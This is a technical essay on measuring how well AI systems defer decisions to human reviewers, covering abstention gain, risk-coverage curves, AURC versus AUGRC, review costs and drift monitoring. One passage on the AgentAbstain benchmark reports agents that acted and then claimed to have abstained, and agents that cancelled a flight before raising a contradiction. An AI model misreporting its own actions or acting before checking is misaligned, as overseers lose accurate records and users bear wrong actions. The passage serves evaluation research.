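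The main obstacle in practice is positivity, the requirement that the system have some chance of answering every case. A system with a fixed confidence threshold never answers cases below it, so no estimator can recover its performance on those cases without further assumptions. When Choe and colleagues tried their method on two image classifiers that differed only in their thresholds, it still correctly found no difference between their counterfactual scores. They attribute this to the classifiers abstaining on similar pictures and having similar hidden scores, which an evaluator could not have known. They suggest that auditors require vendors to build in an agreed minimum chance of answering each case.

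This approach suits an outside auditor when the vendor will not share the hidden predictions. An operator who runs the system can record those predictions and then needs only the correct answers.

### The causal effect of deferring to a person

In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) consider random abstention impractical for systems that defer to people. They ask how deferring a case to a human affects accuracy, which requires separating the correct answer, the human's decision and the model's prediction. They distinguish two scenarios, one where the evaluator can see the model's predictions on deferred cases and one where the evaluator cannot.

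**The predictions are available.** A platform might use a model to detect hate speech and send some posts to human moderators. Its developers can run the model on those posts too, at no risk. For each deferred post, the effect of deferring is 1 if only the human is right, −1 if only the model is right, and 0 otherwise. The average effect is the deferred-case risk minus the reviewer error. Multiplying it by the deferral rate gives the change in the accuracy of the whole system:

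change in system accuracy = (1 − *c*) × (deferred-case risk − reviewer error)

This has the same form as the identity for abstention gain, with reviewer error replacing selective risk. If reviewers in the running example got 10% of deferred cases wrong, deferral would raise accuracy by 20 percentage points on those cases and by 4 percentage points over all 1,000 decisions.

On a hate-speech dataset, Palomba and colleagues found that deferring the 10% of posts best suited to human review raised accuracy by 29.5 points on those posts and by about 3 points overall. On a dataset of galaxy images, deferral lowered accuracy whenever the model handled less than 70% of cases. A workshop version of *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* explains that the model was 84.3% accurate on these images and the human 74.3%. An evaluator who took the human's verdict as the truth would have scored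 the human at 100% and missed the drop in accuracy.

The effect can also differ between groups. When a fifth of chest X-ray cases were deferred, human review raised accuracy by 26 points for male patients. The effect for female patients was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Fewer than 200 X-rays were deferred in total, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit for women. Palomba and colleagues' conclusion that deferral benefits men but not women is therefore too strong.

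In an external audit, the system's owner may refuse to share its predictions on deferred cases. Palomba and colleagues then use regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 85%, the system decides a case at 86% confidence and a human decides one at 84%, but the two cases should be about equally hard. If humans are right on 90% of the cases just below the threshold and the system is right on 80% of those just above it, then deferring borderline cases raises accuracy on them by 10 percentage points.

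The method assumes that neither the human's accuracy nor the model's would jump at the threshold for some other reason. Data can disprove but not confirm this assumption. The method also needs a finely graded score, so it would not work for the model in the kidney audit that produced only five confidence levels.

Even when the method works, its result applies only to borderline cases. It does not show how the system would have done on cases where its confidence was 50%, so it cannot estimate the risk of always acting. It can show whether the threshold is well placed, because an effect near zero means moving the threshold slightly would barely change accuracy. On simulated data, the effect was close to zero when the model handled 40% to 50% of cases, and the system's accuracy peaked in the same range.

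The estimates are less stable than those that use the model's predictions. On the simulated data, the average effects for deferred cases are the same in the workshop and published versions, but the largest effect at the threshold occurs at 80% coverage in the workshop version and at 60% in the published one. On the real datasets, most effects at the threshold were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

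### Which system is the baseline?

The always-act baseline is the same system, with the same instructions, but with its deferral rule turned off. This is easy to set up when the system proposes a decision for every case and a threshold then determines which ones to defer. It is harder when a model has learned to abstain, because that training can also change its answers, and there is no answer to score when it abstains. Instructing the model to answer every question might change the answers it would have given anyway.

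One option is to use the model from before the training as the baseline. The equation from *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention* in the previous section then separates two sources of improvement. The paper calls the answering term "answering ability" and the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong "distinguishing ability".

The table applies this to the language model Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. It compares TruthRL, the training method from the previous section, with a threshold on semantic entropy applied to the same model without that training. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. Both systems answered 72.7% of the questions.

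| | Untrained model with threshold | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | 22.1% | 16.2% |
| Distinguishing ability | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| Answering ability | 0 points | 6.1 points |
| Fall from the untrained model's always-act risk | 17.7 points | 23.6 points |

The equation gives an always-act risk of 39.8% for the untrained model. TruthRL appears to gain 5.9 points more from abstention than the threshold does, but the whole advantage comes from better answers, as in the averages given earlier.

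TruthRL's abstention gain against its own always-act risk is unknown because we don't know how accurate its withheld answers would have been. If it would have done as well on those questions as the untrained model, its always-act risk would be 35.3% and its gain 19.1 points. If training had improved those answers, the gain would be smaller. Reporting the 23.6 points as the benefit of abstention therefore overstates it by at least 4 points, unless training made the withheld answers worse.

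A baseline can also come from a different method. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* uses answers from a separate run of ordinary step-by-step reasoning as the baseline for questions on which its self-questioning method abstained. This helps readers choose between the two methods, but it does not show how self-questioning would have performed without abstention, because self-questioning might have produced different answers.

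### Agents that take many steps

An agent's deferral can change every later step of a task. Suppose an agent that handles refunds defers at its third step, and the reviewer rejects the refund. The agent then writes an explanation to the customer instead of making a payment. If the agent had acted, it would have taken different later steps, which no log contains. An evaluator can use the recorded proposal to check whether the third step was right, but can't tell from it how the task would have ended.

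Measuring always-act risk for whole tasks requires rerunning them from the start without deferral, in a copy of the environment where mistakes do no harm. The runs with deferral also depend on what the reviewer does, so the test also evaluates the review path, as in the clinical audit by Chatrath and colleagues.

It also matters whether the risk is measured per decision or per task. Wu and Lim (2026), in *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, tested an agent on 100 simulated tasks. Jev, a fast model that picks from a fixed list of actions, carries out its choice if its confidence is at least 0.5. Otherwise a stronger language model, standing in for the reviewer, takes over the step.

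| What went wrong | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jev carried out an invalid decision | 1 of 251 decisions | 0.4% |
| A task contained at least one such decision | 1 of 100 tasks | 1% |
| A task failed | 5 of 100 tasks | 5% |

The risk per task is higher than the risk per decision because each task gives Jev several chances to make a mistake. Jev made about 2.5 decisions per task here. If it made 50, and its errors were independent, a 0.4% risk per decision would mean that 18% of tasks contained an error.

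Selective risk did not capture any of the five failures, because all 65 tasks that Jev handled without help succeeded. The failures were among the 35 tasks in which the stronger model took over at least once. In later runs with three different stronger models, Wu and Lim examined 21 failed tasks and found no incorrect decisions by Jev.

When Wu and Lim raised the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, so that Jev deferred more decisions, its invalid decisions fell to zero, but the share of tasks that succeeded also fell, from 95% to 88%. They reran the tasks at each threshold, so these figures include the effects of deferral on later steps. They never had Jev make every decision, so the study does not provide an always-act risk for it.

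A single rerun is weak evidence of what would have happened. Wu and Lim ran the stronger model alone on the same 100 tasks twice, with the same prompts and with the setting that controls random variation at zero. It succeeded on 88 tasks in one run and 91 in the other, and the outcome differed on 15 tasks. The fall from 95% to 88% may therefore be partly due to chance. An always-act baseline for an agent should average several runs of each task.

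### Tasks where the right choice is known in advance

Test designers can avoid much of the problem by building tasks in which they know whether the agent should act. *AgentAbstain* contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. Acting is right in the first task of each pair, and the second changes one detail of the request, the environment or the tools so that acting is wrong. An agent that always acts can score 100% on the first tasks but scores 0% on the second, so it gets no pair fully right. Neither does an agent that always refuses.

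On average, seventeen models from the first half of 2026 or earlier passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both the "act" and "hold back" versions right in 59.5% of task pairs. In 15 of the 17 models, success on one version of a pair had a weak negative correlation with success on the other, so doing a task well did not indicate that a model would also recognise when to stop.

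The simulated environments also record what agents did, which can differ from what they told the user. One task asked the agent to cancel a flight and rebook, but gave contradictory instructions for the new booking. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In 2.6% of the runs in which the agent should have held back, it took the action and then claimed to have abstained. An evaluator who relied on the agent's final message would record a deferral, although the agent had accepted the decision and got it wrong. The accept indicator *a* should therefore come from the record of tool calls.

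These tasks measure whether an agent can tell the two versions apart, but not its always-act risk in live use. Acting is wrong in exactly half of them, so an agent that always acts has a risk of at least 50% on the benchmark. If acting is wrong in only 2% of an operator's real cases, the same agent could have a risk as low as 2% there. To apply the benchmark results to live use, an operator has to estimate how often acting is wrong in live cases and reweight the two halves to match.

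## How to compare thresholds and systems

So far, every figure for the running example has come from a single threshold. The table shows how the system might perform on the same 1,000 decisions at six thresholds, including the original one in the 80% row.

| Coverage | Accepted | Errors among them | Selective risk | Silent-error rate | Abstention gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
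| 90% | 900 | 65 | 7.2% | 6.5% | 2.8 points |
| 80% | 800 | 40 | 5% | 4% | 5 points |
| 60% | 600 | 18 | 3% | 1.8% | 7 points |
| 40% | 400 | 8 | 2% | 0.8% | 8 points |
| 20% | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 8.5 points |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. With a complete log, an evaluator can draw it without rerunning the system, by sorting the decisions by confidence and calculating the error rate above each possible cut-off. If deferring one step changes an agent's later steps, the evaluator has to run the agent again at each threshold.

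Selective risk averages over all accepted decisions, so it can rise only slightly even when many of the newly accepted ones are wrong. Loosening the threshold to raise coverage from 80% to 90% increases selective risk by only 2.2 percentage points, but 25 of the 100 extra decisions are wrong. An operator deciding whether to accept those decisions should consider their 25% error rate and the cost of reviewing them instead.

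The gain keeps growing as coverage falls, so a gain of 8 points means little without the coverage.

### When selective risk falls with coverage

Selective risk falls steadily in this example, but a real curve can rise as coverage falls. *Knowing When Not to Answer* gives a condition, called rank-calibration, that rules this out. For any two thresholds, the decisions between them must have an average loss at least as high as that of the decisions above the stricter one. In the example, the 800 decisions accepted at 80% coverage consist of 600 with an error rate of 3% and 200 with an error rate of 11%, so deferring the 200 lowers the average error rate of the accepted decisions.

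The condition explains less than it seems to, because saying that the group between two thresholds is worse than the group above them is the same as saying that removing it won't raise the average risk. An evaluator therefore has to check the curve itself.

The results in *Knowing When Not to Answer* fail this check on one of the paper's two datasets. Six language models answered questions about biomedical abstracts, and a separate model scored how strongly the text supported or contradicted each answer. For all six, selective risk was higher at 80% coverage than at full coverage. GPT-4o mini's rose from 51.5% to 56.0%, a gain of −4.5 points. The paper says that risk declines consistently, but it rises between these two coverages. It must fall at lower coverages, because the average risk over the whole curve is below the always-act risk. The six results are not independent, since the models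 answered the same questions and shared a scoring model.

The same method worked on the other dataset, where the task is to judge whether evidence supports a scientific claim. Mistral Large's selective risk fell from 59.5% at full coverage to 54.9% at 90% and 50.6% at 80%.

### Why the gain cannot rank systems

Suppose two systems each accept 80% of 1,000 decisions. System X has an always-act risk of 20% and a selective risk of 8%, so its gain is 12 percentage points. System Y has an always-act risk of 6% and a selective risk of 4%, so its gain is 2 points. X has six times the gain, but it carries out 64 wrong decisions, compared with 32 for Y.

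X has the better deferral rule. Of its 200 deferred decisions, 136 would have been wrong, compared with 28 of Y's. But X needs a better rule because it makes more than three times as many errors without deferral. Abstention gain helps a developer check whether the confidence score works, while someone choosing which system to let act unsupervised needs the selective risk.

Comparing the selective risk of systems X and Y is fair only if both accept the same share of decisions. If Y accepted 95% and X 50%, the difference in selective risk would partly reflect how much each left to reviewers. Another option is to fix the selective risk and compare coverage, which shows how much review each system needs to meet the same standard.

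Which system is better can depend on the limit set on selective risk. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) measured how many common-sense questions several language models could answer within different limits. With a limit of 10%, Qwen2.5-3B answered 62.3% of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B answered 60.8%, and each was wrong on 9.0% of the questions it answered. With a limit of 5%, Llama answered 39.1% and Qwen 17.6%, and in 34 of 100 trials no threshold for Qwen met the limit. The two models' risk-coverage curves cross, so neither model is better in general.

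A system at a given coverage can be judged against random deferral and against a perfect ordering, which accepts every correct decision before any wrong one. At 80% coverage, the system in the running example is halfway from random deferral to the perfect ordering, X is 60% of the way, and Y is a third of the way.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) attributes the shortfall from the perfect ordering to five causes: cases that nobody could predict, a model too limited for the task, a score that ranks cases badly, a small test sample, and a remainder that includes changes in the data. A common remedy, rescaling the confidence figures so that 80% confidence means 80% accuracy, rarely reduces the shortfall. If rescaling keeps the cases in the same order, the system accepts the same ones at each coverage and the curve doesn't change, so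 improving it requires a score that reorders the cases.

### One number for the whole curve

To compare many confidence scores with a single figure that does not depend on one threshold, researchers usually use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). AURC is the average selective risk over all coverage levels, so a lower value is better.

Traub and colleagues object that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. An error on the most confident decision counts at every coverage level, including the lowest, where one error is a large share of the few decisions accepted. Among 1,000 decisions, an error on the most confident one adds almost 11 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking.

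Their alternative, AUGRC, averages the silent-error rate instead of the selective risk. An error's weight then falls linearly with its rank, so an error at the top of the ranking counts only about twice as much as one in the middle. The next table compares three rankings of 20 decisions, where rank 1 is the most confident. The third column gives AUROC, a standard measure of the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

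| Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 20 | 90% | 0.50 | 18.2% | 5.25% |
| 10 and 11 | 90% | 0.50 | 7.2% | 5.25% |
| 9, 10 and 11 | 85% | 0.47 | 11.6% | 8.25% |

The first two rows have the same accuracy and AUROC, but the first has two and a half times the AURC of the second. The third row has worse accuracy and AUROC than the first, yet its AURC is better. AUGRC is the same for the first two rows and worst for the third.

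For errors with a loss of 1, AUGRC depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

The formula is exact for large samples and slightly off for 20 decisions. AUGRC equals half the chance that, of two decisions drawn at random, both are wrong or the only wrong one has the higher confidence. In the running example, AUGRC is about 2.3%, compared with 5% for random deferral and 0.5% for a perfect ordering.

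Traub and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. On CIFAR-10 images, one confidence score came with higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but had a worse AURC. A handful of confident errors, out of 446, caused this. Many of the images involved were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may partly measure labelling mistakes.

In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. The rankings were stable across 500 resamplings of the test data, so chance does not explain the change. This shows that the choice of measure matters, but not that AUGRC is better for every user. An operator who plans to accept only the few most confident decisions has reason to weight errors among them heavily, as AURC does.

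Other work has made AURC easier to estimate reliably. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, ICML 2025) rewrites it as an average loss in which each case has its own weight. The paper proves that its estimates approach the true value at a rate of √(ln *n* / *n*) for *n* cases, so going from 1,000 cases to 100,000 shrinks the error bound by a factor of about eight. The objection to AURC's weights still applies.

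Neither area is much use to an operator who has already chosen a threshold. A hospital that will run at 80% coverage does not benefit from good performance at 30%. Traub and colleagues themselves recommend using selective risk at the chosen threshold for a specific application.

### Comparing with random deferral

Deferral reduces the number of wrong actions partly by choosing the right cases and partly by acting less often. A control that defers the same number of cases at random shows how much the second effect contributes. *ACT, WAIT, or EXPERIMENT* proves that the difference between a rule and this control depends only on how far the accepted and deferred cases differ. For errors, the result is

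silent-error rate = *c* × always-act risk − *c* × abstention gain

The first term is the rate under random deferral, which is 8% in the running example. The system's choice of cases lowers the rate by another 4 points, to 4%.

The retail pricing system in *ACT, WAIT, or EXPERIMENT* shows why a system should be compared with a random control that acts equally often. In a simulated market, the system set a price worse than the existing one in 4% of cases, compared with 36% for a policy that always acted. Almost all of this ninefold reduction came from acting rarely. The system changed the price in only 14% of cases, and a random control that changed it as often set a worse price in 5%.

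Dividing the number of harmful price changes by the total number of price changes gives a more informative figure. About 26% of the system's changes were harmful, compared with 36% when it always acted, a gain of about 10 percentage points. Even this gain is uncertain, because in two of the three versions of this market the difference from the random rule was indistinguishable from zero. The system also gave up 5.6% of profit, compared with 5.9% for the random rule and 2.7% when it always acted.

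In a second simulated market, the system's choices mattered more. The system cut harm from 9.9% of cases to 0.2%, while the random rule cut it only to 1.6%. The system's author wrote both simulations, so neither shows how the system would perform in a real market.

Abstention gain doesn't need a random-deferral control, but anyone who reports the silent-error rate or another measure of harm per case should also report its value under random deferral. If deferral doesn't affect later decisions, that value can be calculated with one multiplication.

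### Weighting by consequence

A risk-coverage curve based on error rates gives every error the same weight, and so does a system that defers its least confident decisions first. *CASEL* instead ranks an agent's actions by the probability of failure multiplied by the consequence of failure, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose an agent is about to run a search that has a 30% chance of being wrong and send a payment that has a 5% chance of being wrong. A confidence threshold defers the search first. If the loss is 0.05 for a wasted search and 0.9 for a wrong payment, the expected losses are 0.015 and 0.045, so ranking by expected loss defers the payment first. This ranking accepts more errors in total because those errors do less harm.

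*CASEL* compares the rankings in a simulation where 58% of actions only read data, 28% can be undone and 14% cannot. Averaged over coverages from 10% to 100%, the weighted selective risk was 0.0105 when the system ranked actions by probability of failure, 0.0059 by consequence alone and 0.0053 by the product of the two. Most of the reduction therefore came from knowing which actions could do serious damage. Including the probability of failure as well lowered the risk by about another 10%.

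The simulation also let the system check an action, try it in a sandbox or ask a human to approve it. The next table gives results for tasks of 20 actions, with the same amount of computation under each rule. A serious failure is a failed action with a consequence of at least 0.45.

| How the system allocates scrutiny | Tasks with a serious failure | Tasks with no failure | Actions sent for human approval |
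|---|---|---|---|
| By probability of failure | 14.8% | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| By probability × consequence | 5.8% | 46.3% | 12.6% |
| By expected loss plus the cost of each check | 7.0% | 47.0% | 8.7% |

Both rules that use consequences at least halve the serious failures, but slightly more tasks fail in some way. The more elaborate rule in the last row, which the paper proposes, prevents no more harm than the simple product but needs about 30% fewer approvals. Another variant, which gave each task a fixed risk budget, did worse, with serious failures in 11.8% of tasks. Once the budget ran out, it applied scrutiny to harmless actions late in the task.

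These results depend on the assumption that human approval removes 96% of failures, a figure nobody measured. They also depend on someone setting the consequences sensibly. When the simulated system underestimated every consequence by half, serious failures rose to 18.8% of tasks.

### Sampling error

A selective risk measured on a sample is an estimate. The usual exact interval, the Clopper-Pearson interval, contains every true error rate under which the observed number of errors would not be too surprising. With 40 errors in 800 accepted decisions, the 95% interval runs from 3.6% to 6.7%, so one day of data in the running example isn't enough to tell whether the selective risk is below 5%, or even below 6%.

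Small samples of accepted decisions are more misleading than large ones because they often contain no errors. If a system accepts 60 decisions and gets them all right, its measured selective risk is zero. But a system with a true risk of 4.9% would have a 5% chance of doing the same, so the 95% upper confidence limit on its risk is 4.9%. Bringing that limit below 1% requires 299 accepted decisions without an error.

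The gain needs a different method because the always-act risk and the selective risk come from overlapping decisions. A paired bootstrap draws 1,000 decisions at random from the log, with repeats allowed, and keeps each decision's loss together with its accept indicator. It calculates the gain for that sample, then repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which is roughly 3.6 to 6.4 points for the running example. Treating the two risks as independent would give a needlessly wide interval of 2.6 to 7.4.

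The same approach works for two systems tested on the same cases, as long as each draw keeps both systems' results for a case together. For an agent, the evaluator should draw whole tasks, because one misunderstanding can cause errors at several steps.

Choosing a threshold and measuring its risk on the same data makes the risk look too low. Suppose an operator tries 20 confidence scores, each with a true selective risk of 5%, on separate samples of 100 accepted decisions. The score with the fewest errors will have about 1.4 on average, so the operator will expect a risk of about 1.4% instead of 5%. The operator can remove this bias by choosing the score and threshold on one part of the data and measuring the risk on another.

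Testing a rule on separate data from the same source may still not be enough. *ACT, WAIT, or EXPERIMENT* tested thirty simple rules for when to change a price, and one met a standard fixed beforehand. In one simulated market, that rule never acted when the data could not support a decision, but in the other it acted in 55% to 72% of such cases. Its success depended on the market as well as on its selection from the thirty rules.

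### Guaranteeing a limit on selective risk

Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, the one that Dong and Shinnou describe finds a threshold that keeps selective risk below a chosen limit with high probability. It works with any confidence score, however crude, and has four steps:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds and the acceptable chance of failure, for example 5%.
2. Collect labelled cases that played no part in building the system or the list, and count the accepted decisions and errors at each threshold.
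3. Calculate an upper limit on the true selective risk at each threshold, using the exact interval. With six thresholds, each limit may be wrong with a probability of only 5% / 6, so that the chance of any being wrong is at most 5%.
4. Choose the loosest threshold whose upper limit is within the target. If none qualifies, report that the target is out of reach.

The table applies this to the running example, with one day's 1,000 decisions as the labelled cases and a target of 5%.

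| Coverage | Errors / accepted | Measured selective risk | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 / 1,000 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 65 / 900 | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 40 / 800 | 5% | 7.2% |
| 60% | 18 / 600 | 3% | 5.1% |
| 40% | 8 / 400 | 2% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 3 / 200 | 1.5% | 5.1% |

Only the threshold with 40% coverage qualifies. The strictest threshold fails even though it has the lowest measured risk, because 200 decisions are too few. Ten days of labeled data with the same error rates would lower the limit at 60% coverage to about 3.6%. The system could then accept 50% more decisions, leaving fewer for human review.

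Dong and Shinnou tested the method on seven language models, with 100 random splits of the data for each. On general-knowledge questions with a target selective risk of 10%, the method found a threshold every time, and the average selective risk on new questions was between 8.6% and 9.2%. With a target of 5%, it found no threshold for the model Vicuna-7B in 99 of the 100 splits.

The proof does not quite cover these experiments. Dong and Shinnou tried every observed score as a threshold and did not divide the chance of failure among them. They justify this by citing a procedure that tests thresholds in a fixed order, but that procedure must stop at the first failure, and their published algorithm continues. On the common-sense questions, Vicuna-13B met the 5% target in 14 splits, but its average selective risk in those splits was 5.5%.

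The proven version's guarantee is weaker than it may seem. It counts finding no threshold as a success, so if a target is nearly out of reach, the few thresholds that pass may have passed by luck. The guarantee also applies to the average over accepted decisions, so a hospital could meet a 5% error limit overall and still have a 15% error rate for one rare condition.

Stricter targets require much more data. *CASEL* used a similar procedure but calculated the upper limit with Hoeffding's formula, which is simpler and looser. It took one action from each of 40,000 simulated tasks, because actions in the same task are not independent. Even with that much data, the lowest weighted risk it could certify was 1.4%, although the true risk was about 0.35%. For the 60 decisions without an error, Hoeffding's formula gives an upper limit of 15.8% instead of 4.9%.

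### What drift does to the guarantee

The guarantee holds only while future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. Suppose the operator in the example adopts the 40% threshold, with a selective risk of 2%. A supplier then changes its invoice format, and the system misreads 40% of the new invoices but remains highly confident in its readings. If the new invoices make up a tenth of accepted decisions, selective risk rises to 5.8%. The operator may not notice, because the system is as confident as before and the deferral rate may hardly change.

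Detecting this requires new labels. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* proposes labelling a random sample of recent cases and using it to calculate an upper limit on the current risk. The system keeps running while that limit is within the target. If the limit exceeds the target, the system hands its decisions to people, and the operator can return to an earlier model or retrain. An ordinary confidence interval is valid for a single check, and daily checks give it many chances to be wrong, so the paper uses a wider limit that stays valid however often someone checks it.

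For a system that already defers, the sample should come from the accepted decisions, because the limit on selective risk applies to those. The sample has to be fairly large. If 10 of 200 sampled decisions are wrong, the upper confidence limit on the system's risk is 8.3% for a single check and higher for repeated checks. With a sample that small, a system with a true risk of 5% and a target of 7% would often stop unnecessarily.

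In tests on two collections of images and one artificial stream of data, the method had almost no periods of unsafe operation and outperformed a system that relied on a confidence threshold alone. In practice, it still responds to changes in risk with a delay, because labels may take days to arrive and the limit applies to the average over a recent window. If the risk jumps from 2% to 10% and only the last tenth of the window reflects the change, the average is still 2.8%.

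## What review costs and how often reviewers are wrong

The abstention gain ignores what reviewers do with the cases they receive. System risk includes it, because it is the average loss over all decisions, whoever made them:

system risk = *c* × selective risk + (1 − *c*) × reviewer error

Reviewer error is the share of deferred decisions that are still wrong after review. If reviewers in the running example get 10% of the 200 deferred decisions wrong, 20 errors remain among them. The 800 accepted decisions contain another 40 errors, so the total is 60 errors in 1,000 decisions, a system risk of 6%.

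The realised gain is the always-act risk minus the system risk. The accepted decisions contribute the same errors to both, so they cancel out:

**realised gain = (1 − *c*) × (deferred-case risk − reviewer error)**

The realised gain is the change in accuracy that Palomba and colleagues estimate. In the example, it is 4 points, one less than the abstention gain. It is smaller than the abstention gain when reviewers are wrong more often on deferred cases than the system is on the cases it keeps, and larger when they are wrong less often.

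In research on learning to defer, systems are trained to minimise the sum of system risk and any penalty for review. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) allows the human to use information that the classifier doesn't have, which is one reason a reviewer can be right about a case that is hard for the system.

Reviewers can also make correct proposals wrong. If their mistakes fall at random, 14 of the 20 remaining errors come from correct proposals that they overturned. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends counting four outcomes separately: errors the reviewer corrects, errors the reviewer accepts, correct outputs the reviewer changes, and ambiguous cases the reviewer passes on.

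### When more review makes the result worse

Suppose the operator sets a stricter threshold and the system defers 400 cases, 76 of which it would have gotten wrong. It accepts the other 600 decisions with 24 errors, so selective risk falls to 4% and the abstention gain rises from 5 to 6 points. But even if the reviewers' error rate stays at 10% with twice as many cases, they leave 40 errors in the deferred cases. That brings the total to 64 errors and raises system risk from 6% to 6.4%.

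The stricter threshold adds errors because reviewers get 10% of the extra 200 cases wrong, while only 16 of those cases, or 8%, would have been wrong without review.

In the previous section's table of thresholds, the confidence score was slightly better, and the AI would have been wrong on 82 of the 400 deferred cases. Its error rate on the extra cases is then 11%, and system risk falls to 5.8%. The system makes two fewer errors a day with 200 more reviews. The abstention gain rises in both versions, so the operator cannot use it to determine which one applies.

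### Pricing errors and reviews

If each remaining error costs $200, the daily totals are:

| | Always act | Defer 200 | Defer 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention gain | 0 points | 5 points | 6 points |
| Errors after review | 100 | 60 | 64 |
| Total cost at $10 a review | $20,000 | $14,000 | $16,800 |
| Total cost at $50 a review | $20,000 | $22,000 | $32,800 |

Deferring 200 cases a day prevents 40 errors that would have cost $8,000 in total, so deferral breaks even when a review costs $40. It saves $6,000 a day when a review costs $10 and loses $2,000 a day when a review costs $50. The abstention gain is 5 points regardless of the price of a review.

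Review time should be measured on the deferred cases themselves, which tend to take longer than average. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) estimates the time saved by a system that sorts wildlife photographs into those with animals and those without. The system defers about 1,000 photographs a month, or 1%, and a person takes 5 to 10 seconds to review each one. The paper puts the total review time at 3 hours or less, compared with 302 hours without the system. The 302 hours correspond to 10 seconds for each of 109,000 photographs, but the paper also says an easy photograph takes 1 second. If the deferred photographs take 10 seconds each and the rest take 1, a person could do the whole month's work in about 33 hours, so the system saves roughly 90% of the time instead of 99%.

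The price of an error is harder to settle, partly because people disagree about whose losses to count. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue in *RADE*, a framework for the costs of running language models, that the price should cover everyone a failure affects, including users and third parties. An operator who counts only refunds and fines will undervalue review. If each error in the example also costs a customer $300, the total daily cost is $40,000 when the system defers 200 cases at $50 a review and $50,000 when it always acts.

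### When review pays

The same comparison works for a single decision. Let *p* be the probability that the system's proposal is right, *L* the cost of an error, *k* the cost of a review and *r* the reviewer error. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*. Review costs *k* and leaves an expected loss of *rL*. Review is therefore cheaper when *k* + *rL* is less than (1 − *p*)*L*, and dividing by *L* gives

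**review if *p* < 1 − *r* − *k*/*L***

Lonkar proves this rule for software that reads fields such as the total on an invoice. If an error costs $200 and reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, the system should defer decisions that are less than 85% likely to be right when a review costs $10, and less than 65% likely when it costs $50. The 200 deferred proposals in the example are right 70% of the time on average, so reviewing them saves money at $10 per review but loses money at $50.

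Even if reviews were free, the system should act on any decision that it is more than 90% likely to get right. Making errors more harmful doesn't change this, because it only shrinks the *k*/*L* term. An operator who sends every high-stakes decision to a person will get worse results on the ones where the system is more accurate, assuming mistakes by either are equally harmful.

Cheap errors justify much less review. If a wrong product description costs $20 and a review costs $10, only descriptions with less than a 40% chance of being right are worth reviewing. If a wrong total costs $2,000, that threshold rises to 89.5%. Lonkar concludes that one confidence threshold will not generally suit every field. The paper is theoretical and does not measure these costs or error rates.

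Chow's rule has the same form. The system acts when *p* is greater than 1 minus the expected loss from deferral, which is *r* + *k*/*L*, measured in errors. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) treats the classical reject option as the special case in which whoever receives the deferred case is always right. An operator who assumes this in the example would set the expected loss from deferral at 0.05 instead of 0.15. The system would then also defer decisions that are 85% to 95% likely to be right, even though deferring them has a higher expected loss than acting on them.

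When the expected cost of reviewer errors is added to the cost of review, a single confidence threshold works only if reviewers are equally likely to err on every case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejection depends on the case. Suppose a review costs $10, an error costs $200, and the system is 80% sure of its reading of each of two invoices. One is blurred, and reviewers misread such invoices 30% of the time. The other has an unusual layout, and reviewers misread those 2% of the time. The system should act on the blurred invoice, because 80% is above its threshold of 65%, and defer the other, because 80% is below its threshold of 93%.

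The rule requires a probability, whereas a risk-coverage curve needs only a ranking. But the probability has to be accurate only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that, with a deferral penalty of 0.2, the system acts whether its answer is 88% or 96% likely to be right.

The 2021 survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* notes that if the deferral price is too high, always making a prediction is cheaper. For a yes-or-no decision, the more likely answer is right at least half the time, so review can save money only if the deferral price is below 0.5. In the example, review must therefore cost less than $80.

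Some harms have no defensible price. Abbas and colleagues propose keeping harms such as severe clinical errors out of the cost calculation and setting a maximum probability for each. The operator first finds the policies that stay within these limits, then chooses the one with the best net value. Under this approach, reviews that lose $2,000 a day could still be necessary if the system would exceed a limit without them.

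Mistakes that spread through an agent's later actions give another reason to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent that takes a share *a* of its actions without review, where *h* is the expected harm from each and β measures how strongly errors spread:

expected cost per action = *k*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + β*a*)

The model has no confidence score, so it treats all actions alike. If errors do not spread (β = 0), the lowest-cost policy is to review everything when *h* exceeds *k* and nothing when *h* is lower. If errors spread, the best share can lie in between, at (*k* − *h*) / (2β*h*). In the book's low-stakes case, the initial harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, yet it is still best to review about a fifth of actions. The formula assumes that reviewed actions do no harm, so it overestimates how much to review when reviewers make mistakes.

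### Reviews needed to avoid one error

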